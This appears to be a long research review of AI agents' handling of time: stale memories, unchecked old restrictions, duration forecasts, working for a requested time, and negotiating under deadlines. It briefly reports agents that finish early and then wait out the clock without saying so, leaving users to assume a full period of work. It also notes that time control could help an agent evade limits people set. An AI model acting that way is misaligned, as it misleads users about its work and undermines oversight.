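In ordinary conversation, a user may mention something that makes an assistant's old note wrong without referring to the note. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who cycles to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. The assistant shouldn't suggest a cycle route for this week's commute, even though the user never said they had stopped cycling.

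STALE contains 400 such cases, hidden in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens. In half of them, the new remark concerns the same matter as the old one, as when a user who lived in Seattle sets up utilities in a new flat in Portland. In the other half, as with the broken leg, the model has to work out that a change in one matter affects another. Each case comes with three questions:

1. A direct question asks whether the old fact still holds: does the user still cycle to work?
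2. A misleading request takes the old fact for granted: since the user cycles every day, can the assistant write a maintenance plan for the bike?
3. An open request mentions neither fact: can the assistant suggest a commute for this week?

| System | Direct question | Misleading request | Open request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
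| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best model without a special memory system. It usually answered correctly when asked directly whether a fact was out of date, but accepted the user's mistaken assumptions in most cases. This is a serious weakness for an agent resuming old work, because returning users often have outdated assumptions.

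LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems tested, retrieved the new remark for 68 percent of the open requests but still answered 79 percent of those wrongly. When a new remark arrived, LightMem often found the old memory that the remark contradicted, but it marked only 3 percent of these memories for updating, so the store usually kept both the old version and the new one.

When new information arrives, CUPMem, a prototype by the same researchers, decides which old notes that information affects. For instance, a note about a move triggers a check of notes about commuting. CUPMem then marks each old note as still valid, replaced, out of date or uncertain. This helped greatly with misleading requests but much less with open ones.

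An answer can depend on an old fact without stating it, which may be why open requests are hard to fix. A list of weekend ideas in Seattle doesn't contain the sentence "you live in Seattle". Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, therefore let the model write a draft, listed the facts about the user that had changed, and checked the draft against each of them. With Claude Sonnet 5 writing the drafts, the score on STALE rose from 39.5 to 73.6 percent. (The judge was a different model, so these figures aren't strictly comparable with those in the table.)

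The drawback was that when nothing had changed, the full version still rewrote 80 percent of the answers, mostly to ask the user for needless confirmation. A version that only repaired clear errors scored 72.3 percent and rewrote 3 percent of such answers, which seems a much better trade-off.

Keeping an explicit record of the current state also helps on a separate set of 234 long scenarios. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) added one model call to each of six memory and search systems to keep such a record. The share of answers that reflected the current state rose by 32 to 67 percentage points. Based on a comparison with added text of the same length, 15 to 32 of those points came from the record itself.

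STALE sometimes expects a stronger conclusion than the evidence supports. In one case, a user who lived in Portland finds a bark scorpion in a boot after dry heat drove it indoors. The model is supposed to conclude that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could be on holiday. It may be wiser for an assistant to ask than to change its notes without telling the user, so a low score on such cases is weaker evidence of a fault than a low score on the broken-leg case.

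### Restrictions that nobody rechecks

An agent that takes over old work inherits rules, such as "don't use this supplier" or "don't repeat this discount". It may have a link to the document behind each rule but only enough time to open a few. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, studied which documents the agent opens.

In the main scenario, an agent has six one-line notes about a company's marketing. According to one, a targeted discount drove customers away and must not be used again. A later record withdrew that ban, but the note wasn't updated. The agent is allowed to look up two of the notes, and it would find the later record if it looked up this one. A competitor then cuts its prices, which makes the discount tempting.

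Six models from the Claude and GPT-5.6 families looked up the note containing the ban in only 20 to 23 percent of runs, apparently because they treated a firm prohibition as settled. Picking two notes at random would have included it 33 percent of the time. When Nakayashiki removed the ban but kept the rest of the note, the models looked it up in 67 to 73 percent of runs.

As a result, they followed the outdated ban in about three-quarters of the runs in which a later record had withdrawn it. But in the main run and its repeat, all 69 decisions the models made after looking up the ban matched the current record. When the experimenter used one of the two look-ups for the ban, correct decisions rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. Repeats with new wording, a purchasing scenario and ten other models also showed gains of 61 to 73 points.

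That intervention requires knowing which note is out of date. Telling the agent to prefer notes that state a limit on one of the possible actions worked without this knowledge, raising correct decisions from 16 out of 150 to all 150. Adding the date of the latest record to every note had no clear effect. The scenario favoured the instruction because only three notes stated limits and the outdated one happened to block the tempting action. When the agent could look up only one note, it chose the right one 44 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for a random choice among the three.

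An agent should not drop a restriction just because it is old. It should check whether the restriction still applies, and follow it until the check shows that it doesn't. Following an outdated restriction may make the user miss an opportunity, but ignoring a valid one can do lasting harm.

### A procedure for resuming

The steps below combine the remedies that worked in these studies. Nobody has tested them as a whole.

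1. **Save notes that will make sense later.** Write "the evening of 1 March 2026" instead of "tonight". Keep the user's own words and the date on which the user wrote them, and don't change that date when tidying the note.
2. **Measure the gap.** When a message arrives, the harness compares its time with that of the previous one. If a plan or deadline in the notes falls between the two, or if the gap is long enough for other notes to have gone stale, it runs the remaining steps before the model answers.
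3. **Compare the dates in code.** For Mary, the harness could add: "Today is Friday, 5 June 2026. The check-up was due on Wednesday, 6 May, at 9 am, 30 days ago. No record shows whether it took place." It should compare times as well as dates, because at noon on 6 May the appointment is already over.
4. **Deal with replaced facts.** Leave them out of the context unless the user asks about the past. If the harness can't tell which version is current, it should supply both with their dates.
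5. **Check what the next action depends on.** Start with restrictions on that action. Then look at the present state of anything the agent left unfinished, such as a file that someone else may have edited or a job that may have ended.
6. **Check the draft.** Does it prepare the user for something that has passed, assume an outcome that nobody recorded, or rely on a fact that has changed? Check the answer itself, even if the reasoning gets the date right.
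7. **Help first, then ask what matters.** The judges in the study by Su and colleagues rejected six answers that only asked which event the user meant. A better reply to Mary would be: "Nothing in my notes needs preparing for tonight, so you can rest. Your check-up was due on 6 May. Did you go, or would you like help rebooking?"
8. **Save the reply.** If Mary answers that she missed the appointment, record that with the date, so that the agent doesn't ask again next month.

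To test an agent, a builder can save one conversation about a future appointment and replay it with the clock set to a day before the appointment, a month after and four months after. Each date needs several runs. The agent should give preparation advice only on the earliest date. On the two later dates, it shouldn't write as if the appointment had gone ahead.

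## Estimating and controlling how long work takes

Suppose a user gives an agent a messy spreadsheet to clean an hour before a meeting. The agent needs different skills depending on whether the user asks how long the work will take, asks afterwards how long it took, or tells the agent to keep improving the file until the hour is up.

An agent must forecast a duration from what it learned in training, because there is no work to time yet. Once the work is finished, the agent can look for times in its transcript to report how long it took. Duration-following means working for as long as the user asked, so the agent must check a clock and keep going even when the task already looks done.

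An agent can have one of these skills without the others. In October 2026, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko reported that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra typically missed by a factor of 2.9. When they asked Astra to work for a set time, it typically missed by a factor of only 1.18.

### How to measure a miss

Both figures are deviation factors. For a single run,

deviation factor = the larger of (actual time ÷ target time) and (target time ÷ actual time)

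A run that lasts exactly as long as requested scores 1, and one that lasts twice or half as long scores 2. The score for *n* runs is the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of their factors. Averaging the plain ratios of actual to requested time would let errors cancel out. If an agent worked twice as long as requested in one run and half as long in another, its ratios would be 2 and ½, and their geometric mean would be 1, the same as for two perfect runs.

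Anthropic's Fable 5.1 provides a good example. It worked three times on the same programming contest problem, which has no final answer because a better program always scores higher:

| Time requested | Time worked | Deviation factor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3.6 minutes | 2.78 |
| 40 minutes | 12 minutes | 3.33 |
| 150 minutes | 61 minutes | 2.46 |

The overall deviation factor is

(2.78 × 3.33 × 2.46)^(1/3) ≈ 2.8

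Fable stopped far too early every time, but it did respond to the request. Between the first run and the last, the requested time grew 15-fold and the time worked grew 17-fold. The log-log slope measures this response. It is the exponent *s* in

time worked ≈ c × (time requested)^s

fitted to the logarithms of the times. A slope of 1 means that doubling the request doubles the working time, and a slope of 0 means that the request makes no difference. For these three runs, the slope is about 1.04, which is almost ideal. The error is in *c*, which the slope leaves out. If *s* is exactly 1, *c* is about 0.35, so Fable worked for roughly a third of the time requested.

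A user could roughly correct for this by asking for three times as long. That wouldn't work if the slope were near 0, because the agent would stop at about the same point however long the user asked for. An evaluation should therefore report both numbers.

### Forecasting short tasks

Garikaparthi gave four models 68 short tasks, such as writing a small program, summarising a text or finding a bug. Before doing each task, the model forecast how many seconds it would need. Most tasks took between 1 and 90 seconds.

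| Model | Median of forecast ÷ actual time | Correlation between forecast and actual time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.11 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 3.60 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | −0.06 |

A correlation of 1 means that forecasts rose exactly in line with actual times, and 0 means that the two were unrelated. GPT-5 and GPT-4o often forecast tens of seconds to minutes, as would suit a person, for work that took them a few seconds. The two small open models had medians closer to 1, but probably by luck, because their forecasts had no clear relationship to how long each task took.

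GPT-5's forecasts were too long, but less so at higher reasoning settings. The median ratio of forecast to actual time fell from 7.8 at the lowest setting to 3.8 at the highest, mainly because the extra reasoning slowed its replies, and apparently not because it judged its own speed better. Qwen3-8B's forecasts were too short even without reasoning, and fell to 0.59 of the actual time when it reasoned before answering. Neither model seems to have allowed for the time its reasoning would take.

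A scheduler might only need to know which of two tasks will take longer. The models got this right almost every time when Garikaparthi paired tasks at random, because the durations were usually far apart. Garikaparthi therefore put together 26 harder pairs. In 11 of them, the task with the higher difficulty rating was quicker. For example, FizzBuzz, a standard beginner's programming exercise, took 4.7 seconds, while swapping two variables, which was rated easier, took 20.3 seconds.

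GPT-5 chose correctly in 2 of these 11 reversed pairs, or 18 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. It probably judged by apparent difficulty. The other three models scored between 45 and 55 percent.

The sample is only 11 pairs. A model that guesses has a 3.3 percent chance of getting two or fewer right, and if four models guess independently, the chance that at least one does that badly is about 12 percent. Some of the pairs were also practically ties, such as 8.3 against 8.4 seconds. The models' success on random pairs is just as relevant to a developer, because it shows that judging by difficulty is good enough when tasks differ clearly in length.

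### Forecasting longer work

AgentTime tests newer agents on longer work. Its 222 tasks come from 18 existing benchmarks and include exam questions, document editing, software projects and AI research. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex, all at the highest reasoning setting. They asked each agent to forecast how many minutes it would take to do a task. In a separate session, the agent did the task with no time limit while a timer outside its container measured the run.

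| Agent | Median forecast | Median actual time | Forecasts that were too long | Deviation factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 83% | 3.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 66% | 2.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 63% | 2.6 |

The identical medians might mean that the agents give one stock answer, as two older agents nearly did. When asked to rebuild computer programs from scratch, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both usually forecast about an hour and a half. Opus forecast 99 minutes on average and took 85, but it looked well calibrated only because its runs happened to last about as long as its usual forecast. GPT-5.5 forecast 72 minutes on average and took 17.5. The log-log slopes of forecast against actual time were only 0.24 and 0.19.

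On the full set of tasks, the slopes for the three newer agents were between 0.89 and 1.12, so they did forecast longer times for longer tasks. The models may have improved, but the test was also easier in one respect, because it takes less skill to see that a research project will take longer than an exam question than to rank similar programming jobs. Garikaparthi's random pairs were easier than the reversed ones for the same reason.

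Sol's forecasts were about three times too long on average, so a developer could divide them by three. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which fits the published figures well, this would reduce the deviation factor from 3.8 to about 2.6. A 30-minute forecast would become 10 minutes, but the job might easily take 4 or 26 minutes.

Human durations in training data can't fully explain why newer models' forecasts are too long. In 4,100 short sessions, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked models how long a task would take either the model or a person. Fable 5 forecast about four times as long for a skilled professional as for itself, and Sol about three times as long. For rebuilding LuaJIT, a large and intricate program, Fable 5 forecast 8 hours for itself and 4,000 hours for a person. But on short tasks, neither model expected to be faster than a person. Human durations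 may therefore still explain Garikaparthi's results, since the tasks in that study were all short.

Agents make the opposite error when they forecast token use. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, had eight models inspect 500 software repair tasks and forecast how many tokens each would take. All eight models forecast too few, and the correlation between forecast and actual use was never above 0.39. Human estimates of difficulty also predicted token use poorly. About 7 percent of the tasks that experts thought would take a person under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task they thought would take over an hour.

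Agents probably forecast their running time and their token use separately. If they calculated time from a token count, forecasting too few tokens would tend to make the time forecast too short as well. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks differ, and because the underestimates were largest for input tokens, which models process much faster than they generate output.

### Comparison with the planning fallacy

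People tend to expect their own projects to finish sooner than they do, even when they know that similar projects ran late. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. In the best-known study, *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994), 37 students predicted that they would hand in their theses in 33.9 days on average, but they took 55.5. Fewer than a third finished by the date they had predicted, and fewer than half finished by the date they gave assuming everything would go as badly as possible.

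Ofengenden and Andriushchenko conclude that agents err in the opposite direction from students. Their results show this, but the two kinds of forecast are not closely comparable. The students predicted a date several weeks away, and other commitments could delay them, whereas the agents predicted working time on jobs that mostly took minutes. *Self-regulation of time*, a paper on how students judge their study time, treats these as separate kinds of prediction and notes that researchers disagree about whether people tend to overestimate or underestimate.

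*Time Predictions* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2018) reviewed studies of many kinds of work and found no general bias toward overestimating or underestimating how long it takes. People tended to underestimate large tasks, and software projects of at least 100 hours overran by a median of about 20 percent. But people tended to overestimate small tasks, so they might overestimate many of AgentTime's tasks too.

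People and agents differ more clearly in the size of their errors. In the studies that Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen reviewed, the average error in people's forecasts was typically 20 to 30 percent. Fable had the best deviation factor of the three agents, 2.6, which is like allowing 26 minutes for a ten-minute job.

Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen also describe a statistical effect that can distort claims about short tasks. Suppose several equally skilled workers do the same job, and someone forecasts 100 hours for each. Some will finish early and others late because of luck. If a researcher then sorts the jobs by actual time, the "short" jobs will look overestimated and the "long" ones underestimated, although the job was the same each time. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, an earlier post about the AgentTime project, reports that forecasts were worst on short tasks and close to the actual times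 only for jobs of several hours. This kind of sorting could explain at least some of that pattern.

Buehler and colleagues found that students' forecasts were no longer too optimistic when the students had to connect them to how similar work had gone before. Garikaparthi tried something similar with GPT-5 by telling it how far off one of its forecasts had been. Its average overestimate fell from 13.2 times the actual duration to 2.3 times. But the tasks before and after the feedback were different, and individual forecasts were still wrong by a factor of two to four.

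The harness's records of how long each type of task takes are a more reliable basis for an estimate than the model's forecast, and Garikaparthi recommends using them instead. The estimate should still be a range, because an agent doesn't work the same way every time. When Bai and colleagues ran each task four times with the same agent, the run that used the most tokens used about twice as many as the run that used the fewest.

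### Saying afterwards how long it took

Garikaparthi also asked the models how long each reply had taken. The question included the task and the reply but no times. GPT-4o gave 42 seconds for replies that had taken 8, and GPT-5 gave 32 seconds for replies that had taken 19. OLMo3-7B gave 30 seconds for replies that had taken 27, but it was close only by luck, since its estimates didn't rise and fall with the actual times.

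GPT-5 and GPT-4o could run programs and edit files in six longer tasks. The table gives each run's length in seconds, followed by the forecast and the later estimate as multiples of that length.

| Task | GPT-5: actual | Forecast | Afterwards | GPT-4o: actual | Forecast | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a web page | 53 | 6.8 | 13 | 8 | 11 | 1.2 |
| Debug a project | 44 | 9.5 | 6.8 | 12 | 15 | 2.5 |
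| Analyse data | 41 | 5.9 | 4.4 | 616 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Build a command-line tool | 75 | 8.0 | 0.4 | 615 | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| Tidy old code | 67 | 7.1 | 28 | 609 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Write tests | 57 | 26 | 4.8 | 611 | 2.0 | 0.02 |

Doing the work did not make the estimates more accurate. GPT-5's estimates ranged from less than half the true time to 28 times as long. GPT-4o completed only two of the six tasks, and its other four runs all ended between 609 and 616 seconds, which suggests that a ten-minute limit stopped them. Its forecasts for those four are hard to judge because nobody knows how long the work would have taken. Its later estimates of how long those four runs had lasted were still far too short.

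The newer agents in AgentTime did far better when their transcripts contained clues about time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko took each agent's finished runs on 23 tasks, none of which had a requested duration, and asked how long each run had taken. They did this under five conditions:

- The agent continued the session with a tool that reported the elapsed time.
- It continued the session with its ordinary tools.
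- It continued the session with no tools.
- The model received a copy of the transcript, including its earlier reasoning, and had no tools.
- The model received a copy without the reasoning, timestamps or other explicit clues to time.

With the elapsed-time tool, the estimates were almost exact. In the next three conditions, Sol's and Astra's estimates were nearly as good, and Fable's were fairly good, with a deviation factor of about 1.4. Without the clues, Sol's deviation factor rose from 1.07 to 5.38, and Fable's and Astra's rose to about 2.6. Astra at first gave no number in 29 of its 46 answers without the clues, which was reasonable because it had no good way to tell. The researchers then asked it for its best guess.

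The clues were ordinary by-products of computer work. A test program might print that it finished in 2.34 seconds, or a file listing might show when the agent had saved each file. Every transcript the researchers examined contained at least one such clue.

The effect of removing the clues is less clear because the last condition also removed the model's reasoning, so the agent lost evidence of how much it had thought as well as any times. Most of the accuracy that Sol and Astra lost was on ten science exam questions, which leave little record apart from the reasoning. With those questions excluded, the deviation factors without clues were 2.0 for Fable, 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra. An agent that has used many tools can therefore still make a fair estimate from what it did.

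An agent may estimate how long its work has taken largely from the amount of text in the transcript. In an earlier set of 200 runs per harness, the number of visible events in a transcript correlated with running time at 0.91 in Claude Code and 0.52 in Codex. The agents' own estimates correlated slightly less, at 0.86 and 0.48. Transcript length can therefore be a good guide within one harness and one kind of task, but a developer can't assume this will hold elsewhere.

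Garikaparthi concludes that models have no sense of their own running time, and that adding timestamps won't solve the underlying problem. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko conclude that an agent can fairly easily estimate how long past work took if it can see clues. Their results are more alike than their conclusions, because without the clues the newer agents also made large errors. Neither study found evidence of an internal clock. But AgentTime shows that outside information can make an agent's estimates nearly exact, whether or not the model has any sense of time. The harness can nearly always supply that information, so this is enough for most practical purposes. It doesn't help with forecasts, because the work that would leave the clues hasn't happened yet.

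### Working for a requested time

To test duration-following, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked each agent to work on each of the 222 tasks for three lengths of time, each usually about four times as long as the one before, such as 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes. The longest request was 60 hours. Every run began in a new session. They told the agents to work for the "full" time and complete the task as well as possible. All the agents could check a clock, and the researchers never prompted them to continue if they stopped early.

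A run counted as on time if it ended within 5 percent of the requested time. The last column shows how much longer each agent worked on the same task when the requested time was 16 times as long.

| Agent | On time | Early | Late | Deviation factor | Increase for a 16-fold request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 55% | 41% | 2.86 | 1.9-fold |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 13% | 48% | 1.77 | 5.0-fold |
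| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 3% | 34% | 1.18 | 12.1-fold |

The 5 percent limit is strict for short requests. An agent asked to take 75 seconds must finish between 71 and 79 seconds, and a single step can take longer than that window. Most of Astra's misses were small overruns of this kind. Its late runs typically lasted 1.15 times the requested time.

It also isn't entirely clear from the instruction whether a late run is a failure. The agent is told to complete the task but not to stop when the time is up, and some tasks can't be done in the shortest time. Stopping early clearly violates the instruction. If only early stops count as failures, Astra succeeded in 97 percent of runs, Sol in 87 percent and Fable in 45 percent. The order is the same as when late runs also count as failures, but Sol's success rate is much higher.

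Fable mostly worked for as long as the task seemed to need. At the shortest time requested for each task, it exceeded that time in 79 percent of cases. At the longest, it stopped early in 89 percent of cases, typically after less than a third of the period. The main exceptions were open-ended jobs, like the programming contest problem, where there is always something left to improve. Its log-log slope was 0.77 on the five benchmarks of that type and 0.16 on the other 13, where requesting a longer time made little difference.

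This resembles Vierordt's law, the tendency of people to overestimate short intervals and underestimate long ones. But Fable could produce the same pattern without misjudging time. An agent that ignores the requested duration and always works for ten minutes will run over when asked for two minutes and finish early when asked for an hour.

Fable also overran in some runs because it often did most of its thinking before first checking the clock, then counted the requested time from that check. In one run, it had 75 seconds for a chemistry question but reasoned for ten minutes before its first check. It then wrote that it was checking the clock to pace itself to the requested time, and answered a quarter of an hour into the run. It knew the current time but had no record of when it had started. The user's message could include the start time, though nobody has tested whether this would change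 Fable's behaviour.

### Is it the model or the harness?

Fable ran in Claude Code and Astra in Codex, so the harness might have caused the difference between them. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* had named the harness as a factor in running time. To test this, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko swapped the harnesses on 34 tasks, with requested times of up to 80 minutes.

| Model | Harness | On time | Deviation factor | Log-log slope |
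|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 5% | 3.14 | 0.07 |
| Fable 5.1 | Codex | 1% | 2.99 | 0.23 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 61% | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Code | 27% | 1.34 | 0.78 |

Changing the model moved the slope by about 0.7, while changing the harness moved it by about 0.15, so the model accounts for most of the difference. Sol and Astra differed widely even though both ran in Codex.

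The harness had other effects. Fable typically ran 1.7 times as long in Codex as in Claude Code, without answering more questions correctly. Astra was on time less than half as often in Claude Code as in Codex, and all its misses there were late. The swapped runs went through an intermediary service, OpenRouter, and each of Astra's steps took about 25 seconds, which makes a 75-second request hard to time precisely. When the researchers repeated some of Astra's Codex runs through the same service, it was on time in 7 of 20 instead of 12, so the service probably explains part of the drop.

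The reason Astra follows requests so much better than Fable is unknown. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suspect the difference comes from training that rewards following instructions about duration.

### What an agent does with the time

An agent can finish on time without having worked the whole time. The researchers read the transcripts of some on-time runs, leaving out exam questions. They counted an agent as still working near the end if its result changed in the last fifth of the run or if a job it needed was running. Astra met that standard in 11 of 49 runs. In another 24, it was rechecking earlier work, and in the remaining 14 it appeared to have finished and then ran a command that waits. Sol waited in this way in 3 of 13 runs, and Fable was still working in all four of its runs. These samples are small and come mostly from three of the benchmarks, so the shares could be quite different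 for other work.

When a task takes less time than the user requested, checking the work again can be useful, and waiting may be the most sensible response to an impossible instruction. But if an exam question takes 20 seconds, most users would rather have the answer at once than wait the 20 minutes they requested. It is a problem if an agent finishes in ten minutes and returns after exactly an hour without saying so, because the user will assume that the result reflects an hour of work.

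Asking the agents to work longer seldom led to better results. Each agent scored the same on nearly two-thirds of the tasks whether it was asked to work for the shortest time or the longest. Fable hardly used any extra time, so its scores are little evidence of whether extra time helps. Astra worked about 12 times as long when asked for the longest time as for the shortest. Its score rose on 23 percent of tasks and was unchanged on 64 percent, so it must have fallen on about 13 percent. Extra time might occasionally spoil good work, but most of the falls were probably due to chance variation between runs. If so, some of the rises were too, and extra time helped on fewer than 23 percent of tasks.

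Bai and colleagues found something similar when the same agent repeated a task. Accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the next cheapest, then levelled off. In the most expensive runs, the agents more often reopened and re-edited files.

Extra time can still make a large difference on a particular task. On one computer-use task, Fable scored 36 percent when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100 percent when asked to work for an hour. A user who wants a full hour's work should therefore choose a task with room for improvement, list what the agent should do after it finishes a first version, and ask it to report when it finished each part. If the user only wants a good answer within an hour, "stop when you are done, and take no more than an hour" is a better instruction.

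Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested each requested duration only once per task and used a single wording, so a builder should repeat the test with the agent and instructions that users will have. Three durations, each 16 times the last (or four times for slow tasks), are enough to show whether the agent's running time grows in proportion to the request, if the builder runs each several times and uses a timer the agent can't control. The builder should then read the end of each transcript to see whether the agent was still working. The researchers add that control over running time is dual-use, because it makes an agent easier to direct but could also help it get around limits that people set.

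## Acting under deadlines and at set times

If a user asks for an hour's work, running five minutes over does little harm, but missing a deadline can make the whole result useless. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) gives the example of a negotiation assistant with a decent offer and 30 seconds left. If it doesn't notice how little time remains and holds out for slightly better terms, it gets no deal.

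To decide whether to start another step, an agent has to compare two quantities:

start the step if time left > time the step needs

An agent can hurry too little or too much if it misjudges either the time left before a deadline or how long a task will take. Suppose a test takes 6 minutes. If 3 minutes are left but the agent assumes it has 10, it will start the test and miss the deadline. If 10 minutes are left but it assumes it has 2, it will skip a test it had time for. It will also skip the test if it knows it has 10 minutes but expects the test to take 15.

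### Negotiating against the clock

Sehgal and colleagues had two copies of the same model negotiate a job offer, one as the hiring manager and one as the candidate. They had to settle seven matters, including salary, holiday and start date. Each side had a private table showing how many points it would get for each option, and some trades benefited both. Either side could walk away and take an alternative worth 4,500 points.

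In the main experiment, each pair had 240, 300 or 360 seconds. Generating a message used up time, and so did "speaking" it at a simulated 150 words per minute, a rule the prompt explained. The agents had no clock tool. The researchers presented the limit in four ways:

- The prompt stated the total time once, at the start.
- A countdown such as "137 seconds left" also came with every message from the other side.
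- Instead of a countdown, every message came with a note that the deadline was approaching and the agent should act with urgency. The note contained no number.
- There was no time limit, but the two sides could send only 5 to 9 messages in total.

GPT-5.1-chat-latest, which powered ChatGPT at the time, reached agreement in 4 percent of negotiations when the prompt stated the time once and in 32 percent with the countdown. The urgency note raised the rate further. With a limit on messages, 98 to 100 percent of the negotiations ended in agreement.

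The countdown affected which offers the agents accepted much more than which offers they made. With or without it, the last offer was worth about 19,500 points to the two sides combined, compared with 9,000 if they walked away. Agents told the time limit only once usually let such an offer lapse. For offers of equal value under the same time limit, the countdown multiplied the odds of acceptance by about 6.4.

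The table shows how often each model reached agreement, averaged over the three time limits.

| Model | Limit stated once | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 44.7% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 4.0% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.3% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, medium reasoning | 0.0% | 3.7% |
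| Claude Sonnet 4.5, very high reasoning | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 31.3% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 0.0% | 3.0% |

Only five of the ten differences are statistically clear, and some of the low scores are weak evidence of whether a model can keep track of time. GPT-5 generated about 1,800 tokens of reasoning before each message, so a pair exchanged only two or three messages before time ran out. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 31 percent to zero when the researchers turned on its reasoning.

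Sehgal and colleagues suspect that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a weak negotiator in this game, but its long messages may have mattered as much. When run without reasoning, it wrote about 200 words per message, which took 80 seconds to "speak". It had the speaking rate, so it could have calculated that three such messages would take four minutes.

The countdown's benefit doesn't depend on the simulated speech. When the researchers removed the speaking delay and set a limit of 30 seconds, the countdown raised GPT-5.1-chat-latest's agreement rate from 1 to 84 percent. The evidence was weaker in a second, harder scenario, where agreement rose from zero to between 3 and 5 percent at the three longest limits.

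### Why a limit on turns is easier

GPT-5.1-chat-latest can negotiate when the limit is on messages instead of time, so a lack of negotiating ability doesn't explain the failures. With five messages in total, 99 percent of pairs reached a deal. Of the 500 negotiations with limited messages, five ended without a deal, each because one side chose to walk away and not because the turns ran out. When the prompt stated the time limit once, pairs exchanged 6.7 messages on average, so most had enough turns to reach an agreement but didn't.

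A model can count the messages in its context, but it can't count seconds that way.

| Limit | What uses it up | Can the model work out what is left from its text? |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | Each message | Yes |
| Context | Every token, including tool results | Roughly, if it has the total |
| Wall-clock time | Generating, running tools and waiting | Only with outside information or a known, steady speed |

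This makes poor time tracking a likely cause, but Sehgal and colleagues do not claim to have proved it. A turn limit also means that long messages don't bring the deadline closer, and it may call for different tactics. The countdown could help because the agents cannot track time, because a limit stated once loses influence as the conversation grows, or because any reminder pushes a model towards closing the deal.

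The urgency note gave no information about the time left, yet it produced more agreements than the countdown did. This is evidence that at least part of the difficulty lies in turning time pressure into a decision to accept. The models that checked the date but still prepared the user for an appointment that had already passed had a similar problem.

In May 2026, the researchers tried two more prompts. One repeated the total limit at every turn. The other told each agent to count the words so far before every message and divide by 2.5 words per second to estimate the time left. Results for the same model had shifted since the first experiments, so the researchers ran new comparisons for each prompt. The table shows how many percentage points each prompt changed the agreement rate, compared with stating the limit once.

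| Model | Limit repeated | Countdown, same batch | Own estimate | Countdown, same batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +7.3 | +28.0 | +12.4 | +27.0 |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | +4.4 | +20.7 | +34.0 | +22.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | −2.7 | +9.0 | −2.0 | +19.0 |

Repeating the time limit helped little, so the limit's fading influence can't be the main cause. Having GPT-5.1-chat-latest estimate the time helped it more than showing it a true countdown, even though the estimation formula ignored generation time and so overstated the time left. This model could apparently track time well enough when told to and given a method, but it didn't do so unprompted.

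The same instruction lowered GPT-5-mini's agreement rate in a version without the speaking delay. With a 240-second limit, the rate was 98 percent when the prompt stated the limit once and 21 percent when the model had to make estimates. With a 360-second limit, the rates were 95 and 60 percent. The drop was smaller with the longer limit, which suggests that making the estimates used up much of the time, but the researchers did not establish the cause.

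No people took part, so it is unknown whether a person who was told the time limit only once would do better than the models. All the models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Can a model use its own text as a clock?

Wang and colleagues propose that models treat tokens as units of time and infer how much real time has passed from the length and order of the text. Estimating time from a word count is a version of this idea, which they call the token-time hypothesis. They tested the hypothesis in 2025 with three experiments.

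In the first, models usually picked the reply that had taken longer to generate when reply length was the main clue. The researchers then added a log with the start and end time of each reply. In some versions, they changed the log to show the longer reply taking less time, as can happen when a server is busy, so the correct answer was the shorter reply.

| Model | Log agrees with length | Log contradicts length | Log contradicts length, token counts shown |
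|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81% | 27% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 48% | 16% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97% | 83% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 99% | 98% | 94% |
| QwQ-32B | 99% | 99% | 99% |

The proposal fails here in two ways. Text length is a poor measure of elapsed time when speed varies, and the four models without built-in reasoning often relied on it even when the prompt included the actual times. The two reasoning models nearly always used the log, and seem to fall back on length when they have no better information.

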